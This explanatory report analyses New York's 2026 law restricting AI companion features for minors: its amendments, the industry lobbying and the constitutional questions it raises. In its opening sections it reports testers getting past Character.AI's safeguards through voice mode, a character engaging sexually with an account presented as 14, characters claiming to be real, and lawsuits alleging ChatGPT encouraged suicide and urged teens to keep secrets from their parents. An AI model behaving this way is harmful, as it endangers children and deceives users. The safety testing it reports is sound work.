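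The group's product tests are more direct evidence of danger. For the Character.AI review, published in April 2025 with advice from psychiatrists at a Stanford University laboratory, testers set up accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. They checked for behaviour such as sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI refused many of the sexual prompts from the teenage accounts, but some testers found that switching to voice mode seemed to remove the safeguards. In one voice conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated that age explicitly. Some characters insisted they were real, despite the platform's disclaimers.

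The group rated the risk "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use the platform. It saw some benefits, such as creative writing and advice on handling peer pressure, but thought teenagers couldn't reliably get these without the dangers.

Such tests are useful because they show what a chatbot will do when someone pushes it, as a curious 14-year-old may. But they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Chatbots also change quickly, so a test from April 2025 is weak evidence about the products that New York will regulate from January 2027.

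The group's own ratings also vary between products. It has rated Claude "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The New York law applies the same twelve prohibitions to all of them. That makes sense if the prohibited features are dangerous wherever they appear, but the ratings suggest that the rest of a product's design also matters.

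### Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Supporters of the law most often cite the case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death Hochul and Bores both mentioned. Gioino reported that Adam's parents allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT brought up suicide twelve times as often as he did and normalised his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company argued that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

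Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still keep returning to the subject of suicide. Steyer did not mention the dispute in his June statement. He thanked Maria Raine for speaking out after a chatbot had "coached" her son to suicide, as though this were an established fact.

BKReader reported that Adam's parents called the law "a significant step forward" and said their son would still be alive "but not for a harmful relationship with an unregulated AI chatbot". Their case fits the group's argument because Adam was using a general assistant, not a companion app. If the allegations are true, they show that an ordinary chatbot can do the most serious kind of harm. They don't show how common this is, or whether the imitation of a friend did more damage than the content of the replies. The law forbids both, so its supporters don't have to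 settle which did more damage, but the answer matters for judging the restrictions on opinions, memory and small talk about feelings.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. According to Gioino, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives unsafe medical advice, feeds users' paranoia and coaches them in suicide and violence. Arizona alleges that it pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

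These allegations support the group's view that the problem extends beyond a few companion apps. But the states are suing under existing laws. If they win, it will be harder to argue that attorneys general needed a special chatbot law to act against the worst conduct. A special law could still make such cases easier by listing what is forbidden.

### The group's dealings with AI companies

Common Sense Media takes money from some of the companies whose products it criticises. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which sets safety standards and tests AI products, lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, along with several philanthropists and foundations. The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. On the institute's website, the group acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, but says it keeps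 "complete editorial independence" over the results. The "high risk" rating for ChatGPT-5 suggests the group is willing to criticise a funder's product, although the rating would be weaker evidence if it was issued before the funding began.

The 2025 companion survey does not raise the same concern, because its report names only private donors and foundations as funders. Funding from an AI company would also be an odd explanation for the group's support of the New York law, since technology trade groups opposed it. A more likely source of bias is that the group campaigned for the bill for over a year and can now present it to parents and donors as a victory.

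The group's work with OpenAI in California drew more criticism. After the veto in October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that would have let voters adopt chatbot rules directly. OpenAI responded in December with a competing measure modelled on the weaker law that California had already passed. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics called this manipulative and said it was meant to block stronger protections. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

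In the announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure, which Steyer called "the strongest measure of its kind in the United States". He said the group welcomed OpenAI's "full support" and that working together was better than confusing voters with two measures. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped the measure would become a model for other states, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

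KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that Steve Padilla, a California state senator, objected to putting the rules into the state constitution because they would be too hard to revise there. Steyer answered that he would use whatever combination of strategies got child safety rules passed. According to LAist, some child safety advocates suspected that OpenAI had sought the deal because it feared an outright ban for children in California, like Australia's ban on social media for under-16s.

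By March the group was also backing a bill in California's legislature. Its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) praised the bill's three sponsors, including Padilla, for "doing what the industry has refused to do". The deal with OpenAI evidently didn't stop the group from supporting other legislation or criticising the industry.

The merged measure also overlapped with the New York bill. It would have stopped AI systems from creating emotional dependence in children, simulating romantic relationships with them or making them think they were talking to a human. OpenAI therefore publicly supported some of the main ideas behind New York's law nine months before Hochul signed it, though not its list of twelve features.

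The California deal seems to have required a concession. The two organisations dropped a clause that would have let parents and children sue AI companies over harm, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. When Gonzalez introduced the New York bill in January 2026, it too would have allowed affected users to sue, but the law that Steyer praised in October leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone.

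## What did Tech:NYC object to, and had the bill already been changed?

In October, Tech:NYC complained that the law was vague and overbroad and that it could cut children off from AI learning tools. By then, lawmakers had rewritten the bill twice. They had removed injured users' right to sue, as the industry had asked, but had kept the wide definition of a chatbot and made several of the bans stricter.

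### The October statement

News coverage of the signing only summarizes Tech:NYC's statement. The subheading of Stanciuc's article, published two days after Hochul signed the bill, mentions a warning from an unnamed "tech industry group" that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. This matches Tech:NYC's second complaint.

The summary leaves out who spoke for Tech:NYC, which parts of the law the group found vague and which learning tools it had in mind, so it's unclear what would have satisfied the group. An objection to the age limit of 18, for example, would call for a different fix from an objection to the ban on flattery. Other trade groups explained their reasons at length, but Tech:NYC may not share them.

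The statement came too late to affect the text Hochul signed. A specific complaint would be more useful than a general one for influencing a chapter amendment or the attorney general's regulations.

### What Tech:NYC had said about earlier AI policies

Tech:NYC's president and chief executive, Julie Samuels, signed its December 2025 statement on the RAISE Act. The statement names no member companies, so it's unclear from it which of them shaped the group's position. Members' interests in the chatbot law probably differ, because those that offer a chatbot to the public have to deal with all twelve features, while those that only use chatbots internally are exempt.

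Tech:NYC's statement on the RAISE Act shows that the group wanted state AI laws to be more consistent. It welcomed the Act's closer match with California's law because this would reduce "patchwork policy" and give companies operating in several states clearer expectations while Congress had not acted. Hochul gave a similar reason, saying the Act created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York to require 'warning labels' for social media*.

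Tech:NYC welcomed the revised RAISE Act even though it requires developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours, as Bloomberg Government reported. The revised version also set up a new state office that they must pay to register with. So the group can accept a fairly demanding law if it resembles California's. That makes its objection to the chatbot law somewhat more informative than a complaint from a group that opposes every AI law, although its warning about the RAISE Act in June 2025 was just as gloomy, and it welcomed the revised version within six months.

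Tech:NYC also took a position on AI in schools eight weeks before Hochul signed the chatbot law. On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, or two thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools would teach pupils to think critically about AI and hold trials in a few classrooms.

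The city's announcement quoted Julie Samuels as one of its outside supporters. Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026) described her praise as having "a pointed caveat", in which she cited a finding that New York now has more technology jobs than the San Francisco Bay Area. Fortune connected this to the argument that children need early experience with AI to avoid a skills gap.

Tech:NYC praised a moratorium on classroom AI and then warned that the state's chatbot law could deprive children of AI learning tools. These positions are compatible because the moratorium lasts a year and applies to younger pupils in public schools, whereas the chatbot law is permanent, covers everyone under 18 and applies at home too. Tech:NYC's praise was qualified, but it suggests that the group doesn't regard every restriction on children's use of AI as unacceptable.

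### Three versions of the chatbot bill

The sponsors amended the Senate bill on 11 May and 1 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9051* (2026). FastDemocracy's *A 10379* (2026) lists the same two dates for the Assembly bill, plus an earlier amendment on 23 March that made it match the Senate's January text in substance. The table compares the three main versions: the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as Gonzalez introduced it, and the two amended versions, *S. 9051--A* (2026) and *S. 9051--B* (2026).

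| | 27 January | 11 May | 1 June (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term defined | Advanced chatbot | Advanced chatbot | Covered AI companion |
| Who may sue | Injured individuals and the attorney general | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Exemptions | Customer service; internal use by businesses and government agencies | The same, but a customer service bot must be unable to discuss other topics | Single-purpose customer service; single-purpose efficiency, research or technical help; internal use by businesses |
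| Age limit | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 18 |
| Age checks | Methods permitted under Article 45 | The same | The same, with fallback rules until the Article 45 rules start |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | The same | 1 January 2027 |

The maximum civil penalty was $25,000 per violation in all three versions. The $5,000 figure in Common Sense Media's fact sheet matches none of them, so it is either a mistake or from a draft that the sponsors never introduced.

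### How injured users lost the right to sue

Under the January text, anyone injured by a violation could have sued for compensation, punitive damages (extra money meant to punish the company) and legal fees. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm themself and the user then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption).

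That presumption could have mattered more than the right to sue. Causation is disputed in the Raine case, and it is very hard to prove when a person had other troubles. Under the January text, a New York family in the same position would have had to show that the chatbot encouraged the self-harm, and the company would then have had to prove that the encouragement made no difference.

The industry objected as early as 25 February, when CCIA (2026) complained that the right to sue would open the state's courts "to anyone" and lead to expensive claims based on subjective criteria. "Anyone" was an exaggeration, because only someone injured by the violation could have sued, and few teenagers could show that flattery had injured them. But defeating even a weak claim can cost a start-up a lot of money, so the worry about cost was reasonable.

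The New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026), the text of 23 March, still included the right to sue. The Assembly's *A. 10379--B* (2026), published on 11 May, and the Senate text of the same day removed it, 25 days before the bill's final passage.

None of the texts explains the change, which came nearly eleven weeks after CCIA's complaint. The sponsors may have given in to the industry, or may have expected the governor to ask for the same change later. Common Sense Media kept supporting the bill without this provision, as it had reportedly done with its California ballot measure.

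The deletion explains why the signed law defines "responsible party" but never uses the term. In January, the bill used it outside the definition only in the provision on private lawsuits, to identify whom an injured person could sue. The sponsors removed that provision but left the definition in.

They also removed the only clear route to suing a developer that made a chatbot but didn't provide it to the public. The prohibition had always applied only to operators, but the January definition of a responsible party included developers, so a family could have sued both the operator of a small character app and the company that developed its chatbot. In June the sponsors also deleted developers from the definition, which by then had no practical effect.

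Without the private right of action, families can still bring claims under other laws, but they will have to prove more to get a remedy. When the Senate's technology committee approved the bill in February, the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* noted that Character.AI and Google had settled several lawsuits in January over minors' use of their chatbots. The families in those cases had no New York chatbot law to rely on.

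### What else changed in May

In May, the sponsors made another change that helped companies by deleting a ban on personal pronouns. The January text barred a chatbot from describing itself to a minor with words such as "I", "my" or "me", so even "I found two mistakes in your working" would have been a violation. Almost every chatbot talks this way, and the rule would have been easy to break by accident.

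But the sponsors also made some of the bans stricter:

- **Flattery.** In January, flattery or sycophancy was unsafe only if the chatbot prioritised it over the user's safety. From May, any flattery or sycophancy counted.
- **Opinions.** The sponsors added the words "prompted or unprompted", so a child's request for an opinion no longer left room to argue that the chatbot could give one.
- **Authority.** They added authority figures to the personal and professional relationships that a chatbot may not claim to have with a minor.
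- **Deception.** They added the ban on deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature.

The change to flattery is probably the largest of these. The signed law prohibits telling a 12-year-old that her ordinary poem is wonderful, which the January text would almost certainly have allowed because such praise puts nobody in danger. The May revision therefore gave companies more ways to break the law, although it also reduced the number of possible plaintiffs.

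One change in May weakened the protection against sexual content. The January text banned both "sexually explicit interactions" and activities designed to "lure the user into" them. The May text kept the ban on explicit conduct but dropped the one on luring, and it tied "sexually explicit conduct" to a single part of the federal definition. A chatbot that builds up to an explicit scene over several days now violates this paragraph of the bill only once the scene becomes explicit, although it would probably have broken the ban on claiming a personal relationship long before then.

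### What changed in June

On 1 June, the sponsors replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" and changed the bill's title to match. The wording of the main test for what counts as one did not change. The sponsors also added the bill's first definitions of artificial intelligence and generative AI, which made the category clearer but not noticeably smaller.

The new exemption for efficiency, research and technical assistance was a real concession, at least for tools that can't discuss anything else. The sponsors also stopped requiring exempt customer service bots to give only direct responses to a user's prompts, so such a bot may now start a conversation about a late delivery. But they removed government agencies from the exemption for internal use. A company that supplies a staff chatbot to a city department may therefore have to consider whether any 17-year-old interns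 use it, while the same chatbot in a private firm would be exempt.

The June text also omits some words from the paragraph on suicide and self-harm, which in January and May had covered promoting or facilitating "substantial physical harm to others". As a result, a chatbot that encourages a 15-year-old to attack a classmate doesn't violate that paragraph, although it might violate another, for example by telling him to keep the plan secret. The sponsors' reason for the deletion is unclear, and CCIA didn't mention the subject in its letter three days later.

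The fixed start date of 1 January 2027 gave companies less time to prepare than the earlier versions, under which the law would have started 180 days after signing. On 1 June, the fixed date was seven months away, which was more than 180 days. But Hochul didn't sign until 28 October. Under the old rule the law would have started on 26 April 2027, so operators lost 115 days of preparation.

### Which industry requests did lawmakers meet?

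The organised opponents that wrote dated letters were CCIA and the Business Council. The table compares their main requests and complaints with the law as signed.

| Request or complaint | From | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals shouldn't be able to sue | CCIA, February | Met on 11 May |
| The law shouldn't reach research tools | CCIA, February and June | Partly met on 1 June, for single-purpose tools |
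| The definition of a chatbot is too broad | CCIA and the Business Council | Not met, apart from the new exemption |
| Required age checks contradict the "actual knowledge" standard | Business Council, May | Not met |
| Cover only users under 13 | CCIA, June and July | Not met |
| Build on the 2025 companion law instead | CCIA, June | Not met |
| Veto the bill | CCIA, July | Not met |

The industry therefore did better on who can enforce the law than on what it forbids. Some changes that helped companies, such as removing the pronoun ban, don't match any request in the table. The sponsors may have made them simply because the original wording was impractical.

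The Business Council of New York State's memo almost certainly didn't cause the May changes, because it was dated Saturday, 9 May, and the revised texts appeared the following Monday. The memo addressed the January version of the Senate bill and the March version of the Assembly bill, both of which still included the right to sue. When Bloomberg Government covered the final vote on 5 June, it quoted the memo's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. Lawmakers had by then amended the bill twice more, but the claim could still be right because the broad definition remained.

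In its June letter, CCIA (2026) also relied on outdated text. It criticised the ban on putting flattery "over the user's safety", which the sponsors had replaced on 11 May with a ban on all flattery. It also used the term "advanced chatbots", which had been out of date for three days. CCIA could have made a stronger complaint about flattery with the current text. Its objections to the age limit and to a second law on companions still applied, because the bill had barely changed on those points.

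### From the first letter to the signing

The dated lobbying ran from February to July, and Tech:NYC's statement followed in October:

- **25 February:** CCIA (2026) writes to the Senate's technology committee to oppose the bill. The committee approves it the same day.
- **9 May:** the Business Council issues its memo of opposition.
- **4 June:** CCIA writes to a lawyer for the legislature's minority party and asks lawmakers to set the bill aside. The Senate passes it that day.
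- **5 June:** the Assembly passes the bill, and the Tech Oversight Project calls on Hochul to sign it.
- **1 July:** CCIA asks Hochul for a veto.
- **28 October:** Hochul signs, and Tech:NYC's objection appears in coverage of the new law.

CCIA's February and June letters came on days when lawmakers voted, which left little time to act on them. Hochul had nearly four months to act on the July request. Its subject line still used the phrase "Unsafe Chatbot Features", which the sponsors had replaced a month earlier, according to the text of CCIA's letter.

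Supporters wanted Hochul to sign the bill as passed, without a rewrite like the one she had negotiated for the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said that large technology companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another that year, and it praised New York's lawmakers for having "refused to let Big Tech write the rules". The praise was mostly fair, because lawmakers had kept the age limit at 18 and widened the ban on flattery. But they had also dropped the right to sue, so the bill that supporters wanted signed unchanged already included the industry's most important gain.

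## Are the law's terms vague or overbroad?

Some of the law's terms are vague or overbroad in the everyday sense. Nobody can say exactly how much praise amounts to flattery, and the ban on personal opinions covers a lot of harmless talk about poems and football. But "vague" and "overbroad" also have technical meanings in American law, and a clause that is vague or overbroad in the everyday sense can still pass both legal tests. News coverage of Tech:NYC's statement doesn't show which sense the group meant.

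### The two legal tests

The vagueness test comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, under which a state must give fair warning before it punishes anyone. In Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), the Supreme Court said a law can fail this test in two ways. It may give a person of ordinary intelligence no reasonable chance to know what it forbids, or it may set so few standards that officials can enforce it however they like. The Court worried most about vague limits on speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

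Courts allow more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Court tolerated more of it in laws with civil penalties and in business regulation, since companies can study a law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. It tolerated less in laws that may interfere with free speech. The chatbot law is a business regulation with civil penalties, but it also regulates words. The Court said that requiring intent can make a law less vague, and an operator can break the chatbot law without intending to.

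In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court said that a law is vague when it is unclear what the state has to prove, not merely when some cases are hard to decide. The Court's standard example of a vague term is "annoying". In Coates v. City of Cincinnati (1971), it struck down a ban on groups behaving on the pavement in a way that annoyed passers-by, because what annoys one person doesn't annoy another.

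Overbreadth is a free speech doctrine, and even a clear law can be overbroad. A ban on mentioning alcohol to minors would be clear, but it would outlaw health lessons about drinking. Under Broadrick v. Oklahoma (1973), a court strikes down a law for overbreadth only if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may properly forbid. If the improper applications are few, courts leave the law in place and address them case by case.

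### What CCIA argued

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made the fullest version of the complaint. It argued that businesses can't tell in advance whether they comply, because the law relies on subjective terms. Its three main examples were putting flattery "over the user's safety", using "matters personal to the user", and simulating companionship. CCIA's *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), the letter of 4 June, and its 1 July veto request to Hochul make the same case in almost the same words.

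Only the second example still applies to the signed law. The phrase about safety comes from the New York State Senate's January text, and the sponsors dropped it in May. "Simulated companionship" was the heading for a group of banned features in January, but in the signed law it appears only in paragraph (h), which depends on future regulations.

The deletion gives operators one fewer unclear test to apply, but it leaves the state defending a ban that covers flattery that endangers nobody. CCIA would therefore have had a stronger complaint about overbreadth than about vagueness.

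CCIA also predicted a chilling effect on useful AI for young people, a claim it had not made in February. This follows from the vagueness complaint, because an operator that can't tell what the law prohibits will remove more than it has to. The letters add that minors might turn to foreign or underground companion services. CCIA offered no evidence for this, though it's plausible. The attorney general may sue operators outside the state, but collecting a penalty from an anonymous website abroad would be harder.

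In February, CCIA asked for a "right to cure", a period in which a company can fix a violation before the state sues. That would have made the law's vague terms less risky for companies. The signed law has no such period, so an operator may first learn how the attorney general interprets "flattery" when the state sues.

### Borderline replies

The invented replies below show where the law's wording gives no clear answer. In each case the user is a minor and the chatbot is an ordinary general assistant.

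| Clause | Reply | Why it might be unlawful | Why it might be lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (d) Flattery | "What a thoughtful question!" | It praises the user for no particular reason | People usually reserve "flattery" for insincere or excessive praise |
| (c) Opinions | "The second draft is stronger." | It is a judgement of taste | The chatbot doesn't present it as its own view |
| (f) Personal matters | "Welcome back, Priya." | The name comes from an earlier session | A first name may be too trivial to count |
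| (b) Authority | "Wrong. Redo questions 4 to 6 before we go on." | The chatbot gives orders as a teacher would | It never claims to be a teacher |
| (k) Engagement | "Want to hear what happens next?" | It keeps the user talking | It overrides no safety guardrail |
| (j) Isolation | "You may have flu, so stay home and avoid people." | It encourages the user to self-isolate | It doesn't cut the user off from help |

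Flattery is probably the vaguest of these. Sycophancy, the other half of paragraph (d), is less vague because AI researchers have a fairly standard test for it. They ask a model a question with a known answer, push back with a wrong one, and see whether the model changes its answer. No comparable test exists for flattery. Whether "your story is brilliant" goes too far depends on the story, the child's age and the reader's standards, which is much like the problem with "annoying". The state can reply that people use the word every day and that courts give undefined words their ordinary meaning. An operator worried about a $25,000 penalty may still drop praise altogether.

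The clause on opinions is clearer than it looks, because it covers only outputs "framed as" the chatbot's own opinions. But it is too broad. It stops a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old "I think Macbeth is guiltier than his wife", even if she asked, and supporters haven't shown that such statements hurt anyone.

The same clause bans "emotional appeals", which could matter in an emergency. Suppose a boy writes that he wants to die and the chatbot answers, "Please don't. I want you to be safe." That reads like an emotional appeal in the chatbot's own voice, and the act has no exception for it. The chatbot may still urge him, in more neutral language, to call a crisis line. No sensible attorney general would sue over the warmer reply, but the Supreme Court said in United States v. Stevens (2010) that it won't uphold an unconstitutional law merely because the government promises to use it responsibly.

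The law's twelve-hour limit is exact, but "matters personal to the user" is ambiguous. It could mean anything about the user, including a favourite team or an exam date, or only intimate matters. Courts often interpret a loose phrase by the words next to it, and this one follows a reference to mental and physical health, which favours the narrow meaning.

"Authority figure role" is easy to apply when a chatbot calls itself a teacher or a police officer. But the clause also covers implying such a role, which a chatbot arguably does whenever it marks answers and sets more work. If giving instructions were enough, the clause would also describe a navigation app that tells a driver to turn left. The better reading is that the clause concerns the status a chatbot claims, whatever its tone.

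Paragraph (k) is garbled. It forbids outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. Grammatically, the outputs do the superseding, though the drafters presumably had in mind a chatbot that puts engagement ahead of those guardrails. The Business Council of New York State called this wording "vague and circular" and said it was unclear how optimising engagement differs from giving a helpful answer. The wording is circular, since an operator's own guardrails set the standard. But an operator knows what its guardrails are, so it has better warning of what is forbidden here than it does about flattery.

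### Clauses with a clear core

Paragraphs (i), (j) and (l) bar a chatbot from urging a 14-year-old to starve herself, telling her to hide their chats from her parents, or writing her a sex scene. Most people would understand the wording in the same way, and an operator doesn't need a lawyer to know that it rules these things out.

The law's terms are unclear at the margins. Paragraph (i) covers outputs that "facilitate" self-harm or disordered eating, and a calorie count or the maximum dose of a painkiller could do that for a very small number of children. CCIA pointed out that a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" could cover basic public health advice. That is true of the phrase alone, but the phrases around it concern secrecy and refusing help, so a court would almost certainly read it as being about those. Paragraph (l) uses a federal definition that Congress wrote for pictures,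 so it is unclear how graphic a written scene has to be to qualify.

Under Williams, doubts of this kind don't invalidate a clause. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), an operator whose chatbot plainly promoted suicide also couldn't defend itself by showing that the clause is unclear when applied to somebody else.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, told the Associated Press, in the report on ABC News, that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said this raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" and could complicate enforcement. That would be a problem for the state, because the attorney general will have to persuade a judge that a particular compliment was flattery. In the comments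 AP reported, Gluck didn't call the law unconstitutional, and she thought other states might use it as a model.

### Could regulations fix the wording?

The attorney general may write rules "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" the law, and her office recently used rules to clarify a loose term in another law, the SAFE for Kids Act. That act applies to platforms on which an addictive feed is a "significant portion" of the service. The final rules set the threshold at 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform, according to Global Dating Insights' *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors*.

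Those rules took almost two years. The office asked for early comments on 1 August 2024, according to Long Island Life & Politics' *AG Proposes Rules Restricting Children's Social Media Use*. It published its proposals in September 2025 (WAMC, *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules*, 2025) and the final version in July 2026. At that pace, chatbot rules begun this winter would be final in late 2028.

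Time on a feed is also much easier to measure than flattery. A rule could still help by listing examples. It could state that specific praise for correct work is allowed, or that a first name is not a personal matter. It probably couldn't restore the safety condition that the legislature deleted. The Business Council also dislikes the rulemaking power in paragraph (h), which it said would create "a continuously moving compliance target". Regulation is therefore a good way to address the vagueness complaint in the long run, but not for January.

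### Could a court remove only the bad clauses?

Yes, but section 2 of the act directs courts to limit any ruling to the part they find invalid, so if a judge struck out the ban on flattery, the other eleven paragraphs would stay in force. This is a strong defence of the law as a whole, but it helps operators less, because they have to guess what flattery means until a judge rules.

California's experience also shows how long courts can take to resolve such challenges. Its legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's privacy and safety online, in 2022. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the whole law in 2023. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel undid most of that order in 2024. The judge then blocked the whole law again, and in March 2026 the same panel undid most of the second order in an opinion by Smith (2026), *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

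The panel kept the block on some provisions because they were probably too vague. These restricted how companies could use children's data and banned "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The penalties were civil, as in New York, but lower than New York's, at most $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. So a court may still block a law for unclear wording even if its penalties are civil and it aims to protect children.

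Commentators drew different but compatible lessons from the ruling. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, stressed that several of the most consequential provisions remained blocked. EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, argued in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that only certain terms were at fault and that California could replace them without changing the substance. Ariel Fox Johnson, an adviser to Common Sense Media, was more positive still. Her *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) described NetChoice's attempts as largely unsuccessful. New York could also redraft "flattery", and the ruling doesn't bind courts there because New York is in a different federal circuit.

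### Don't consumer laws use broad words all the time?

States enforce general consumer protection laws against AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which don't mention chatbots.

This defence works well for paragraph (g), on deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine. The drafters copied its test, whether conduct has the "capacity or tendency to deceive", from New York fraud cases, so judges have decades of rulings to draw on. The defence works much less well for the rules on flattery and authority figures, where there are hardly any rulings. Courts also give misleading advertising little or no free speech protection, but a compliment or an opinion about Macbeth isn't a false claim about a product.

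### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A company challenging the law on free speech grounds would first have to show that the law restricts speech. The best-known ruling on this is in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

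Conway left the question open, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Her ruling also came from a trial court in another state, so it doesn't bind New York judges. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free speech group, called her analysis cursory and noted that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Two think tank papers, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), argue that she was wrong.

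The users' right is probably the better argument, because readers can have a right to read what software writes even if the software has no rights. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a commentator named Branum warned that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. That is a serious objection to leaving output wholly unprotected, though a court could protect it and still uphold some limits for children.

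In *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, Jung, who works for TechFreedom, argues that minors have this right too. The closest Supreme Court precedent is Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that California's studies showed a correlation with aggression but didn't prove that games caused it. New York would face the same difficulty, because the surveys behind its law show that many teenagers confide in chatbots, not that praise or opinions harm them. California had also argued that games were special because they were interactive, and the Court was not persuaded. But a chatbot can ask a user about his parents' divorce, which a game in 2011 couldn't do.

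### Does the law regulate features or content?

If chatbot output is speech, a court must then decide how strictly to review the law. A law is "content-based" if it applies because of the topic or message of speech. Courts presume such laws are unconstitutional unless the state proves they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Courts apply a milder test to other restrictions on speech.

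*The SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025), the conservative think tank EPPC's guide to a proposed bill, advises states to present chatbot laws as regulating features, not content. New York's act follows this pattern in form by banning "design features", but it defines nearly all of them by their output, so a judge has to read the reply to know whether it contains flattery or an opinion. The restriction on old information in (f) comes closest to regulating a feature, since it depends partly on when the chatbot obtained the information.

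Not every clause would fail strict scrutiny. Paragraph (i) is clearly content-based, because it lets a chatbot condemn self-harm but not endorse it, yet the state's reason for it is about as strong as a reason could be. The clauses on flattery and opinions would be at serious risk of failing. A challenger could argue that the 2025 companion law's reminders are a less restrictive way to stop children mistaking a chatbot for a friend, and ask why a 17-year-old needs the same rule as a 7-year-old.

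### Age checks for adults

The Business Council of New York State complained that the law effectively makes every user, including adults, pass an age check before using the restricted features. Supporters of such checks rely on Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. EPPC quotes the Court's statement that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

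That sentence is less sweeping in context. Texas could demand proof of age because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the burden on adults was incidental. The same reasoning fits paragraph (l), on sexual content, but it doesn't obviously extend to a chatbot saying "I think", because minors may well have a right to hear that.

The ruling's reach is disputed. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* says it arguably extends well beyond obscenity. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, deplore that broader reach and cite a June 2026 Sixth Circuit decision in favour of Ohio's social media law for minors as an example.

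The Ninth Circuit's ruling in March supports the same conclusion. California's law told companies either to estimate their users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children, which is roughly the choice New York gives chatbot operators. The panel lifted the block on that requirement because NetChoice hadn't shown that it violated the First Amendment "at all". The ruling was based on missing evidence, so a better-prepared challenger could still win. For now, the age check looks more likely to survive a challenge than the bans on flattery and opinions.

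### Why attacking the whole law is hard

A company can argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to its own product, or it can bring a "facial" challenge, which seeks to invalidate the law as written, for everyone. Trade groups prefer facial challenges because one win protects all their members. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a pair of cases about social media laws in Florida and Texas, the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder to win. A court must first determine everything the law regulates, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the applications that don't.

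The challenger has to supply the facts, and NetChoice didn't in the California case. It focused on companies that publish content and didn't address the state's examples of ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps. Smith acknowledged that an earlier panel had said a full survey might be "unrealistic", but NetChoice still had to attempt one.

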